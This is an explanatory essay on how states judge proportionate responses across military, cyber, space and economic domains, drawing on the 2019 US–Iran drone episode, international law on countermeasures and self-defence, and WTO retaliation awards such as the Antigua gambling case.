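# Judging what counts as a proportionate response across different weapons, targets and domains

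## What a matching response is, and why it is hard to find across domains

When one state harms another, the injured state often wants to respond in equal measure. Proportionality limits how large that response may be. Some rules measure the response against the injury and others against the responding state's aim, so the same response can pass one test and fail another. Proportionality is easiest to judge when the response is in kind, meaning that it uses the same sort of means, or hits the same sort of target, as the original act, such as a tariff imposed in response to a tariff. Quite often the injured state has no such response available, or does not want to use the one it has. It must then decide whether a harm of one form is as large as a harm of another, and states have no agreed way of doing this.

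A matching response is harder to find when the reply is in a different domain from the original act. A domain is the setting in which a state does harm: land, sea, air, space, cyberspace or the economy. The first five are standard military terms. Cyberspace is the newest of them, and Lindsay and Gartzke (2020) note in *Politics by many other means* that the Pentagon called it a domain when it set up US Cyber Command in 2010 and that NATO followed in 2016. The economy is included because governments use sanctions and trade restrictions for much the same purposes as force. A reply in another domain is called a cross-domain response. A reply in the same domain is not necessarily a reply in kind, since a state can respond to the seizure of a tanker at sea by sinking a frigate.

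### The drone shot down in June 2019

On 19 June 2019, Washington time, an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed a US Navy surveillance drone, a variant of the RQ-4 Global Hawk (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Why Trump Called Off a US Military Strike on Iran*). The next day, President Donald Trump's military advisers settled on a plan to strike three sites inside Iran. Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann (2019), in *How Many People Will Be Killed?*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than a dozen legislators, aides and officials. Trump said he asked how many people would die, was told 150, and stopped the strike because he did not think it was proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

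Parts of that account are doubtful. In MPR News' *Bolton defends Trump's canceled Iran strike* (2019), the NPR journalist Ron Elving thought it unlikely that the question of deaths first came up ten minutes before launch. The German broadcaster DW reported that Trump also told NBC he had never given final approval and that no planes were in the air. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, recalled in a memoir passage quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes* that the figure of 150 came from "someone unnamed". It is therefore safer to treat 150 as the number Trump acted on than as a considered military estimate. The evidence for his reason is stronger, because Bolton, who had wanted the strike and thought the cancellation deeply irrational, also remembered Trump calling the strike "not proportionate".

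The United States did respond that Thursday, with a cyber operation. Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, traces how reports of the target changed. Yahoo News, which broke the story, described the target as a part of Iran's Revolutionary Guards involved in threats to shipping. Later reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019), said that Cyber Command had disabled systems controlling Iranian rocket and missile launchers. Two months later, officials gave the New York Times a fuller account. They denied the claim about missiles and said the operation had wiped a database that the Guards used to track tankers in the Persian Gulf and had knocked out some military communication networks. The White House considered this a proportional response to the loss of the drone, according to a summary of the same New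 York Times story by the broadcaster Radio Farda.

These acts could match in at least six ways: deaths, damage, weapon, target, place and legality. Trump compared deaths. The shoot-down caused none, the strike would have caused about 150, and no account of the cyber operation mentions any. Iran may have done the same, since WOAI's *Trump confirms he called off Iran airstrikes 10 minutes before launches* (2019) relayed an Iranian statement that its forces had held back from shooting down a nearby US Navy plane with 35 people aboard. Damage is harder to compare, because the US lost an aircraft while Iran lost data and working networks. It can also exceed what the people who chose the response expected. The Guards were still trying to restore their systems more than two months later, and Chesney notes that US officials were surprised at how long the effects lasted.

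The cancelled strike was the closer match by weapon, because it would have used explosives, as Iran's missile did. Neither option matched the target. Iran's missile hit a reconnaissance aircraft, while the cyber operation hit a system for finding ships, which makes more sense as a response to an earlier attack. Someone had damaged two tankers near the Strait of Hormuz a week before the shoot-down. US officials blamed Iran, and two of them told the Associated Press that planners had offered the cyber options after that attack. A government that counts the tankers as well as the drone can defend a larger response than one that counts only the drone.

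According to The Week's *Trump says he called off Iran strikes*, Iran said the drone was in Iranian airspace and the United States said it was in international airspace. The three sites on the US list were undisputedly on Iranian soil. If Iran was right about the drone's position, it could argue that it had acted lawfully, which would change the legal rule for any US reply.

### Why states try to match

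A matched reply penalizes the first act, and because it is roughly the size of the injury, it also gives the other side a reason to think that nothing worse is coming. That reassurance matters because of the risk of escalation. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Neither side saw Allied gas attacks in the First World War as much of a further step, because Germany had already introduced poison gas. But a matching response can still be seen as escalation. North Vietnamese forces used Laos and Cambodia extensively before US forces launched major operations there, and many people, including Americans, still saw the US operations as a significant escalation.

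In *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane described the wider practice of reciprocity as returning good for good and bad for bad in roughly equivalent amounts. By this definition, a state that answers a border skirmish with an invasion is not reciprocating. Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between particular partners, as when two governments agree to cut tariffs by the same amount. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, may treat their partners as a group, and rely on norms of obligation to keep everyone contributing. Keohane found that neither is a perfect formula for cooperation.

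Retaliation between adversaries is almost always of the specific kind, because they share few norms of obligation and neither trusts that exchanges will balance out over the years. They therefore need a fairly exact equivalence, even though the things exchanged may be as different as a drone and a database.

Some of the best evidence that matching works comes from experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both refuse than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can punish a refusal in the next round. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon 2010) reviews experiments on how hard to punish. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a 1971 experiment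 with teams of students, tit-for-tat drew more cooperation than a harsher rule that returned two refusals for every one. The harsher rule did better than two softer ones that capped any run of retaliation at two or three rounds.

Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, then ran two computer tournaments, with 15 strategies in the first and 63 in the second. Tit-for-tat won both. A more lenient rule, which retaliates only after the other player refuses to cooperate twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It finished 24th in the second, so the right amount of leniency depends on the opponent.

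It is unclear how far this applies to states. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Dina Zinnes, who argued in 1980 that the evidence that states behave this way was mixed. The game also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because both players have the same two moves and can return exactly what they received. A government that answers a cyberattack with sanctions is responding with a different kind of action, so "the same back" has no exact meaning.

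### What goes missing when the domain changes

An injured state could avoid the problem by always replying in kind, but the RAND team gives two reasons why it often cannot. First, the adversaries may not have parallel capabilities or vulnerabilities. A landlocked state, for instance, cannot answer a blockade with a blockade, and a state cannot hack the grid of an enemy whose power stations are not on an open network. Second, a reply in kind may be possible but repugnant, because it would break a principle of conduct the state values. A state that condemns attacks on hospitals will not want to bomb one in return.

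States have practiced deterrence across domains for as long as they have had a choice of weapons. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, give the example of Sparta, which tried to deter Athens with its army while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy. They treat matching within a single domain as a special case of this practice. In their view, states now have more means to choose from, and little is known about some of them. In 2010 the Pentagon convened a working group on the subject, whose participants kept returning to the problem that new capabilities had no observable history of use and no common norms on proportionality. They feared that one side might make a move to calm a crisis and the other might take it as a reason to strike first.

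Familiar weapons are hard to rank too. The RAND team asks whether the first bombing of a city with ordinary explosives would seem more or less escalatory than the first gas attack on a military target, and leaves the question open. The ranking is hard partly because the choice of means sends a message separate from the damage. Lindsay and Gartzke compare it to a duel, in which rivals who choose pistols accept that one of them may die, while rivals who choose rapiers might agree to stop at first blood. The sender does not control how the other side interprets that message. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target purely because they suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took their use as a major escalation.

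### How often conflicts now cross domains

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats operations across several domains as a regular feature of current wars. It opens with Operation Spider Web of June 2025, in which Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Each drone reportedly cost a few thousand dollars at most, and one estimate puts the damage at $7 billion. The aircraft disabled included an estimated 10 to 13 bombers that could also carry nuclear weapons. Russia could not have replied in kind, because Ukraine has no such bombers. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, though officials did not join them. Anyone looking for an equal response would have had to decide whether to measure the harm by the $7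 billion in damage, the dozen or so bombers disabled or the weakening of Russia's nuclear deterrent.

Wan's other examples are the cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and Israel's operations in Iran that June. Wan argues that states have no shared expectations in the newer domains, so an attacker and its target may disagree about how escalatory an operation is. Ministries within one government can disagree as well. A victim may also come to treat a series of small cyber incidents as a use of force, and it is then unclear whether its response should be proportionate to the latest incident or to the whole series. Wan recommends that states start discussing what counts as a legitimate and proportionate response, first with like-minded governments and later with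 rivals.

The United States and Iran have abandoned the restraint they showed in 2019. War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026) judged in June 2026 that renewed hostilities had effectively ended a truce that had partly held since April. In late July, five months into the war, a coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 water and wastewater systems in Minnesota, part of a campaign against utilities in at least seven US states. Iranian-linked actors were among the suspects, but investigators had not formally attributed the attacks when Hopper (2026) described them that August in *The Iran War Hits Home*. If Iran was responsible, it answered air and missile strikes with a cyberattack on water systems.

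### The blackout case

The facts of real episodes are disputed, so an invented one is useful for working through the judgement. In the blackout case, hackers working for State A cut the power to 400,000 homes in State B for six hours. Two people die, and B loses $120 million. A is known to be responsible, whereas responsibility for the Minnesota attacks is in doubt. B's government is considering four replies.

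| Option | Domain | Expected deaths in A | Expected loss to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) A cyberattack on A's power grid | Cyberspace | Not specified | Not specified |
| (ii) A missile strike on the building that the hackers used | Land | 10 | $5 million |
| (iii) Trade measures | Economy | Not specified | $120 million |
| (iv) Jamming one of A's military satellites | Space | Not specified | Not specified |

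Only option (i) is a reply in kind, using the same means against the same sort of target. Even then, B cannot be sure of causing the same harm, because six hours without power may kill nobody in one country and dozens in another, depending on the weather and how many hospitals have working generators. Option (ii) hits the place the attack came from, but it would kill five times as many people as A's hackers did while destroying one twenty-fourth of the value. Option (iii) matches the financial loss exactly but not the two deaths, unless B decides that money can stand in for them. Option (iv) may damage nothing and hurt nobody, but A's generals could see the loss of a military satellite, even for an hour, as preparation for an attack.

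## Deciding which legal rule the response will be judged by

State B's lawyers cannot say whether any of its four options is proportionate until they know which legal rule covers it. A harmed state can rely on retorsion, countermeasures, self-defence or, in wartime, belligerent reprisals. Retorsion has no fixed size limit. A state measures a countermeasure against its own injury, and a reprisal against the enemy's breach of the laws of war. For self-defence, lawyers disagree about whether to measure the force against the attack or against what it takes to stop the attacker. On the second view, B could lawfully fire a missile at the hackers' building while they are preparing another blackout, but the same strike could be unlawful a month after they have dispersed.

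The choice of rule depends on how the law classifies A's act and on whether B's response would break an obligation to A or involve force. A's act may have been lawful, a breach of some obligation, a use of force, or an armed attack, which most states regard as the gravest kind of force. Governments rarely say which rule they are relying on. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, notes that states seldom call their countermeasures by that name, which makes them hard to distinguish from other kinds of self-help.

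### Retorsion

A reply that breaks none of the replying state's obligations is called retorsion and needs no legal justification. The International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, lists limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples in *Countermeasures*, part of the commentary on its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The state's motive does not matter, the other side need not have broken any law, and the reply can take any form. The Commission's rule on proportionality does not apply, so a government could answer a minor insult by ending a billion-dollar aid programme, provided it had never bound itself to give the aid.

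An embargo can breach a treaty with the country it targets. On 1 May 1985 the United States declared a general embargo on trade with Nicaragua, with which it had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956. The International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that the embargo breached that treaty. Against a country with no such treaty, the same embargo might have been retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. B therefore has to check its agreements with A before treating a trade measure as retorsion.

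### Countermeasures and Article 51

A reply that breaks an obligation can still be lawful as a countermeasure if the other state broke international law first. The injured state may act only to make the other state stop its breach or repair the harm, not to punish it. It must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may direct the measure only at the responsible state, should choose reversible effects as far as possible, and must lift the measure once that state complies. It may not use force. If the other state's original act turns out to have been lawful, the countermeasure is itself a breach.

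Article 51 of the Commission's Articles limits the size of a countermeasure. According to the text and commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and the state taking it must also consider how grave the wrongful act was and which rights are at stake. The comparison therefore includes the amount of harm, the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects, and the countermeasure's effect on the rights of the state that broke the rule. The position of third states may also count.

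Older versions of the rule were looser. In the *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1928, between Portugal and Germany, the tribunal was sure only that reprisals "out of all proportion" to the act behind them were unlawful. The Commission's 1996 draft said that countermeasures must not be out of proportion to the gravity and effects of the wrong. The final text states the requirement positively, because the Commission thought a negative wording might allow too much latitude in using a power that states could abuse. The Articles are not a treaty, but the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held in 2002 that Article 51 expresses a recognised principle of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding.

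Article 51 does not require a reply in kind. One reason the International Law Commission gives in *Countermeasures* is that the injured state may have no matching obligation left to suspend, for instance because it has already performed its side of a bargain. Another is that some obligations, such as those protecting human rights, do not allow a reply in kind at all. In a draft of July 2001, the Commission added that limiting states to replies in kind would favour a wrongdoer whose outrages the victim was not prepared to copy. It still thought a countermeasure was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation as the breach, or a closely related one.

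### The Air Services award

The leading example of a tribunal applying the test concerns airline routes. In 1978 the American airline Pan Am planned to resume flights from the US West Coast to Paris via London, with six weekly flights each way. On the way to Paris, it would switch to a smaller aircraft in London. France refused permission. Its 1946 air agreement with the United States had a clause on such changes within French and American territory, and France argued that the agreement allowed them nowhere else. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its aircraft at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London without letting the passengers off.

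The United States proposed arbitration the next day and prepared a countermeasure. Its aviation regulator ordered a halt to Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal for as long as France blocked the Pan Am service. The order was due to take effect on 12 July but never did, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July. They still asked the tribunal to advise on whether the United States had been entitled to act.

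The award, published in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), shows that France and the United States measured the American reply differently. France said that Air France would have lost far more money than Pan Am. It also objected that the United States was suspending undisputed rights in response to the loss of one that France disputed. The United States said that the two services were roughly equivalent. By number of flights alone, the American measure was smaller, at three a week against six.

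The tribunal held that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach". It refused to judge equivalence by comparing the airlines' losses, because France's ban also raised a question of principle about changes of aircraft in third countries. The United States had built its air transport policy on many agreements with other governments, so it had more at stake than one route to Paris. In that context, the US measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The tribunal admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence to prove or disprove proportionality on this basis, so it could make only "a very approximative appreciation".

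All three arbitrators agreed that the United States had been entitled to act. Paul Reuter, whom France had appointed, added that there could still be serious doubts about proportionality. He accepted that questions of principle count but wanted to weigh them by their probable effects. That seems necessary, since a government could otherwise justify almost any response by describing the principle broadly enough. The tribunal warned that countermeasures risk setting off a further reaction. It urged states to use them sparingly and to rely on the other side's good sense rather than its inability to retaliate.

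The award is of only limited help with cross-domain responses. The tribunal could not measure the two acts closely even though both concerned air services under the same agreement. It would have had much less to base a judgment on if the United States had answered the grounded flights with a cyber operation.

A response can be disproportionate even when it concerns the same subject as the breach. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube in breach of a 1977 treaty, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice, as quoted in the United Nations commentary, found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of it, and because the diversion continued to damage the riverside ecology.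 The Court based its finding on the character of Hungary's right and did not put a monetary value on either side's loss.

Some governments think a countermeasure's aim should affect how large it can be. Dias lists the United States, Ireland and Japan among them, and finds a similar view in Denmark's 2023 paper on cyberspace. Under this view, an injured state could take a countermeasure that exceeds its injury if nothing smaller would make the other side comply. In 1992 Austria suggested that necessity should replace proportionality as the test. The Commission disagreed, holding that a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury even when only a larger one would work. Dias agrees, arguing that the alternative could legitimise punishment and raise the risk of escalation.

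The aim of a measure can also count against the state taking it. In a 2007 investment case, a tribunal considered a Mexican tax ostensibly meant to make the United States honour its obligations under the North American trade agreement. It found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued that aim without impairing the protection it owed to foreign investors. A state that wants to be safe under both approaches should therefore choose a measure that exceeds neither the injury it suffered nor what it needs to achieve its aim.

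### Self-defence: the attack or the threat

Countermeasures cannot include force, so a state that wants to use force must rely on self-defence or on authorisation from the UN Security Council. Self-defence falls under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is unrelated to the Commission's Article 51, and it requires an armed attack. The International Court of Justice treats only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks and distinguishes them by their "scale and effects". Schmitt and Johnson (2021) point out in *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations* that only the United States holds that any unlawful use of force is enough.

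A state defending itself against an armed attack must meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. To judge proportionality, some lawyers compare the state's force with the attack it suffered, and others compare it with the force needed to end the threat. Schmitt and Johnson take the second view. They conclude that a state must use less force than the attacker did if that is enough to stop a cyber attack, and may use more if it cannot stop the attack otherwise.

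Comparing the reply with the attack gives decision-makers something concrete to count, but it could leave a state too weak to stop a determined enemy. It could also seem to permit an equal reply after the danger has passed, when the only remaining purpose is punishment. Comparing the reply with the threat avoids both problems. But the defending government itself describes the threat, and a government that fears a long campaign can use one small attack to justify a very large war.

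The International Court of Justice's judgments support both readings. *Nicaragua*, decided in 1986, concerned US support for the contra rebels and US operations that included mining ports and attacking oil installations. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received arms through Nicaragua. The Court held that supplying arms was not an armed attack, so the defence failed. It examined the other conditions anyway and found that the mining and the attacks could not have been proportionate to the aid the Salvadoran rebels had received, which compares the response with the original act. The Court added that the United States had continued long after anyone could reasonably have expected an armed attack from Nicaragua, which compares the response with the threat.

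*Oil Platforms*, decided in 2003, arose from the Iran-Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and US forces destroyed Iranian offshore oil installations in reply. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged an American frigate. US forces then attacked two more Iranian oil complexes in an operation that also hit two Iranian frigates and several other vessels. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for an armed attack in either case. It said that the 1987 strike might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary reply to an armed attack, but that the 1988 operation could not have been, because the mine had neither sunk the ship nor killed anyone.

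In that passage the Court measured the reply against the attack and considered the threat separately, under necessity. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but the Court saw no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that destroying them was not necessary to protect ships. The two comparisons can therefore be used together, one to test the size of the reply and the other to test the need for it. Neither judgment settles which would prevail if they conflicted, as when an enemy makes a small first attack while preparing a large one, because the United States lost both arguments on other grounds. A cautious adviser would look for a reply that passes both tests.

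Where Iran shot down the US drone in June 2019 matters for the same reason. If the drone was in international airspace, the United States could at least argue that Iran had attacked it. If the drone was in Iranian airspace and Iran was entitled to fire, the shoot-down did not wrong the United States, which could respond to it only by retorsion. Even the cyber operation might then have needed another justification, because US officials said they had wiped an Iranian database. Finland, one of the few governments to have said which effects count, treats the deletion of another state's data as relevant to whether an operation violates that state's sovereignty.

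### Reprisals in wartime and harm to civilians

"Reprisal" once covered all unlawful replies, including armed ones in peacetime. The Commission now uses "countermeasure" for non-forcible replies outside armed conflict and leaves belligerent reprisals to the laws of war. A belligerent reprisal is a breach of those laws that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking them. Unlike a reprisal, an ordinary attack on a military target can be lawful without an earlier breach by the enemy.

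Customary law allows a reprisal only in response to a serious breach by the enemy, and only to bring the enemy back to compliance. The state must first have tried other lawful means, and it normally has to give a warning. The decision must be made at the highest level of government. The reprisal must be proportionate to the enemy's breach and end when the enemy complies. It need not be the same kind of act as the breach, so a state could in principle answer the mistreatment of its prisoners with an otherwise unlawful method of fighting enemy troops.

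Few lawful targets for reprisals remain. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against the wounded, medical staff, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 extends the ban to the civilian population generally, civilian objects and the natural environment, among other things. This wider ban does not bind every state in the same way, because the United States has not joined the Protocol and Britain reserved a limited right of reprisal when it ratified in 1998. The reprisals still allowed mostly involve using otherwise forbidden methods against the enemy's armed forces. Even then, a treaty may ban the method completely, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its members.

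A separate rule on civilian harm is also called proportionality. In an armed conflict, commanders may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The size of the enemy's earlier attack does not affect this comparison, so losing a thousand civilians does not entitle an army to kill a thousand in return. An attack expected to kill civilians can also be lawful when the enemy has killed none, if the military advantage is great enough.

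Combatants' deaths do not count under the civilian-harm rule. If all 150 people expected to die in the strike had been Iranian soldiers, that rule would have given Trump no reason to cancel it. His objection to killing 150 people over a drone therefore falls under the law of self-defence, where a state may compare its reply with the attack.

### In-kind and non-cyber replies to cyber operations

Governments often do not know how other states will classify a cyber operation against them. Schmitt and Johnson examine the common belief that a reply in kind is then the safe choice. They define this as a cyber operation of about the same severity, with effects of the same general nature, though not necessarily against the same type of target. If one state floods another's financial network with traffic until it fails, the victim could do the same to the attacker's factories, as long as the consequences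 were not excessive by comparison.

The argument for replying in kind is that the victim can defend the reply even if the two states disagree about whether the first operation violated sovereignty. If it did, the victim can justify a similar reply as a countermeasure. If it did not, the similar reply probably breaks no rule either, which makes it retorsion. A reply in kind also avoids awkward comparisons, such as weighing a disabled government agency against a private company's financial loss. International law does not rank rights in a way that would settle whether a breach of sovereignty is worse than coercive interference in a state's affairs.

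The argument fails when the first operation amounts to a use of force, because a reply of the same severity is then also force, and forcible countermeasures are banned. If the first operation was too small to be an armed attack, the victim cannot rely on self-defence either. A matching reply is then unlawful, though a milder one in another form may be allowed. Bruno Simma, a judge in *Oil Platforms*, suggested that states might take proportionate forcible countermeasures below the level of an armed attack. No state had publicly endorsed the idea when Schmitt and Johnson wrote, and the United States, Britain, France and several others had rejected it for cyber operations.

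An in-kind reply can also be unlawful because it hits a different type of target. Schmitt and Johnson imagine a state that steals commercial secrets online, which is unfriendly but does not in itself break international law. The victim replies by disrupting the other state's digital voting systems during regional elections. The disruption is no more severe than the spying, but it interferes with a government function, so the victim has committed the first unlawful act. The spying state may now take countermeasures, and the victim cannot lawfully answer them with countermeasures of its own.

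Motive also matters, because a state may use retorsion, but not a countermeasure, for revenge. If a government strikes back to punish an operation that it believes was lawful, and other states later decide that the operation was unlawful, the punitive purpose disqualifies the reply as a countermeasure. This weakens the safe-harbour argument, since leaders who order a tit-for-tat reply often want to punish.

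A state can respond to a cyber operation by non-cyber means. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took this position in 2018, and Germany did so in 2021. Dias applies the rule to the ransomware attacks that paralysed Costa Rica's tax and customs systems in 2022. If a state was responsible, Costa Rica could have disabled the computers behind the attacks, frozen that state's assets or suspended payments owed to it. However, Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to countermeasures in cyberspace on legal or political grounds.

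Dias argues that the importance of the rights at stake matters especially in such cases, because losses such as stolen data are hard to quantify. She also advises states to plan further ahead when the countermeasure is a cyber operation, since malware can spread to unintended systems. A non-cyber response may be easier to control, though it is harder to compare with the original harm.

### The blackout case under each rule

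The two deaths in State B matter more to the classification than the $120 million. Schmitt and Johnson report broad agreement that a cyber operation that kills or injures people is a use of force, though A could argue that the deaths were too remote from the hacking. It is much less certain that the blackout was also an armed attack. France's test is whether an operation causes substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage, and two deaths and a six-hour outage might not meet it. On the American view, a use of force would be enough to count as an armed attack.

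If the blackout was a use of force but not an armed attack, B cannot lawfully choose option (i), the only reply in kind, because it would reproduce the effects that made A's act a use of force. If the blackout was an armed attack, B has a right of self-defence, but the power has been back on since the sixth hour, so B must show that more attacks are coming. A strike on the hackers' building might prevent another attack, but blacking out A's cities probably would not, unless the hackers depended on the same grid.

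Option (iii) is the easiest to defend. If it breaks no treaty, it is retorsion. If it does break one, B can call it a countermeasure to obtain reparation, and the equal financial loss helps B's case. B would still have to demand reparation first and lift the measures once A had paid. It would also have to check whether the treaty allows countermeasures, because some trade agreements have their own procedures for retaliation. Jamming the satellite could be a countermeasure if it is brief, reversible and harmless, although a tribunal might give heavy weight to A's interest in its military communications.

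The first three rules in the table apply to the blackout as it happened. The last column covers a case in which A and B are already at war and A's attack broke the laws of war.

| Option | Retorsion | Countermeasure | Self-defence | Belligerent reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Cyberattack on A's power grid | No, because it would very likely violate A's sovereignty | No, if its effects amount to force | Only against an armed attack, and only if it would help stop further attacks | The 1977 Protocol forbids it for its parties if the grid is civilian |
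| (ii) Missile strike on the hackers' building | No, because it is force | No, because it is force | Possible if more attacks are coming; ten deaths against two weigh against it if B must match the attack | Not needed if the building is a military target; the civilian-harm rule still applies |
| (iii) Trade measures costing A $120 million | Yes, if no treaty forbids them | Yes, if they aim at reparation and the treaty does not exclude them | Not needed, because they involve no force | Not needed, because they do not breach the laws of war |
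| (iv) Jamming a military satellite | Only if it breaks no obligation to A | Probably, if it is brief, reversible and harmless | Needed only if the jamming amounts to force | Not needed, because the satellite is a military target |

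## Putting the injury and the response into a common unit

Several legal rules require B to compare its response with its injury. To do this, B has to express a blackout and a missile strike, or a blackout and a tariff, in the same unit. The most developed attempt is at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose arbitrators have set annual dollar limits on retaliation since 1999. They have found this very hard, even though their task is much easier than B's because the harm is commercial, nobody has died and a neutral body does the calculation.

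### The equivalence rule in trade disputes

When a WTO member loses a case and fails to change its law in time, the winner may ask to suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs. Article 22.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which governs these cases, limits the suspension to a level "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment". The winner may therefore withdraw as much as the breach has cost it. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it, and neither side can appeal. Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, reported an October 2025 award allowing the European Union to retaliate by $13.64 million a year over American duties on Spanish olives.

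Before 1995, trade law required only that retaliation be "appropriate". The legal scholar Spamann (2006), in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, concludes that governments must have chosen the stricter word, "equivalent", deliberately. Arbitrators accept that retaliation is meant to make the loser comply, but they have refused to allow more than the equivalent amount because the excess would be a punishment.

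The agreement does not define the unit. Plausible choices, according to Spamann, include the volume of trade, each country's economic gains and losses, and the customs duties collected. Arbitrators have mostly used the volume of trade. Letting the winning country copy the offending measure would not have avoided the choice, because the same measure has different effects depending on which country imposes it. For example, a country that grows bananas for export gains nothing by responding to a banana tariff with one of its own.

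To measure lost trade, arbitrators imagine that the loser had brought its law into compliance by the deadline. They estimate what the winner would then have exported to the loser and subtract what the winner actually exported. The result depends heavily on the imagined law, which is called the counterfactual.

### How $3.4 billion became $21 million

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 80,000 people, had an online betting industry that served mainly American customers. It brought a case in 2003 against US laws that banned such betting. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had broken a promise to open its market to foreign gambling services. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the defence failed because the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic firms alike in remote betting on horse races. The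 United States had until April 2006 to comply, and a further panel found that it had not done so.

Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, almost 7,000 times the United States' estimate of the loss, which was about $500,000. The arbitrators' decision, published as the WTO's *United States* (2007), shows where the gap came from and how they chose a number in between.

Much of the gap between the two sides' estimates of Antigua's loss came from different assumptions about how the United States would have complied with the ruling. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its whole market for remote gambling, while the United States assumed that it would have opened only horse racing. A complete ban on remote betting, for American as well as foreign firms, might also have complied and would have reduced Antigua's loss to zero, but the United States did not press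 the point. The arbitrators held that a counterfactual must be reasonable but need not be the most likely outcome. Two of the three rejected Antigua's counterfactual because the United States had defended its restrictions on moral grounds throughout the case.

The third arbitrator disagreed. The United States had admitted that opening the whole market would count as compliance, and other countries had opened theirs, presumably without ceasing to protect public morals. The arbitrator thought that a state that has won its case may choose the more expensive of several reasonable assumptions, since the loser has had its chance to comply. The disagreement was about what Antigua was entitled to expect, so more data could not have resolved it.

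The data were poor too. Antigua's betting firms did not report their revenue to the regional central bank, so the arbitrators made two rough estimates. One took a consultancy's revenue figures and cut them by a fifth, because anecdotal evidence suggested that 80 per cent of the business was American. The other multiplied the number of jobs lost by the revenue per employee at seven listed betting companies, about $446,000 a year. Both compared the years 2002 to 2006 with 2001, before the US measures took effect. The arbitrators then adjusted each estimate in three steps.

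| Step | Estimate from revenue | Estimate from jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss compared with 2001 | $304 million | $196 million |
| After removing business lost to rival countries in the region | $164 million | $128 million |
| Counting horse racing only, at 11 per cent of betting | $18 million | $14 million |
| Adding growth in American betting of 5 per cent a year | $23 million | $18 million |

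The average of the last two figures is $20.5 million, which the arbitrators rounded up to $21 million. The choice of counterfactual reduced the figure most, since counting only horse racing removed 89 per cent of what was left after the second step. Smaller choices also affected the result. If the arbitrators had taken horse racing's share from American betting shops and tracks, where it was 7 per cent, the third row would have shown $11 million and $9 million. They admitted that they were on "shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties".

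### Retaliation in another sector

Article 22.3 governs where the winner may retaliate and is close to a rule on cross-domain responses. The winner should first seek to suspend obligations in the sector where the breach occurred. If that is not practicable or effective, it may turn to another sector under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if that too is impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are "serious enough". All goods count as one sector, while services and intellectual property are divided into several. Arbitrators check whether the winner considered the facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion.

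The order favours replies in kind, but it gives way when one would be useless. Antigua's breach was in services, and its main imports of services in 2005 were transport ($70.7 million), travel ($40.1 million) and insurance ($35.5 million). Restricting American suppliers would have raised prices for Antiguans and might have hurt tourism, on which the islands depend, but it would have had little effect on the United States. Even ending all trade between the two countries, worth about $180 million a year, would have affected less than 0.02 per cent of American exports.

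Antigua therefore asked to suspend its obligations on intellectual property, including copyright, trademarks and patents, and the arbitrators agreed. A small country can hurt foreign rights holders in this way without making its own imports more expensive. In principle, Antigua could let local firms sell American films or software without paying the rights holders.

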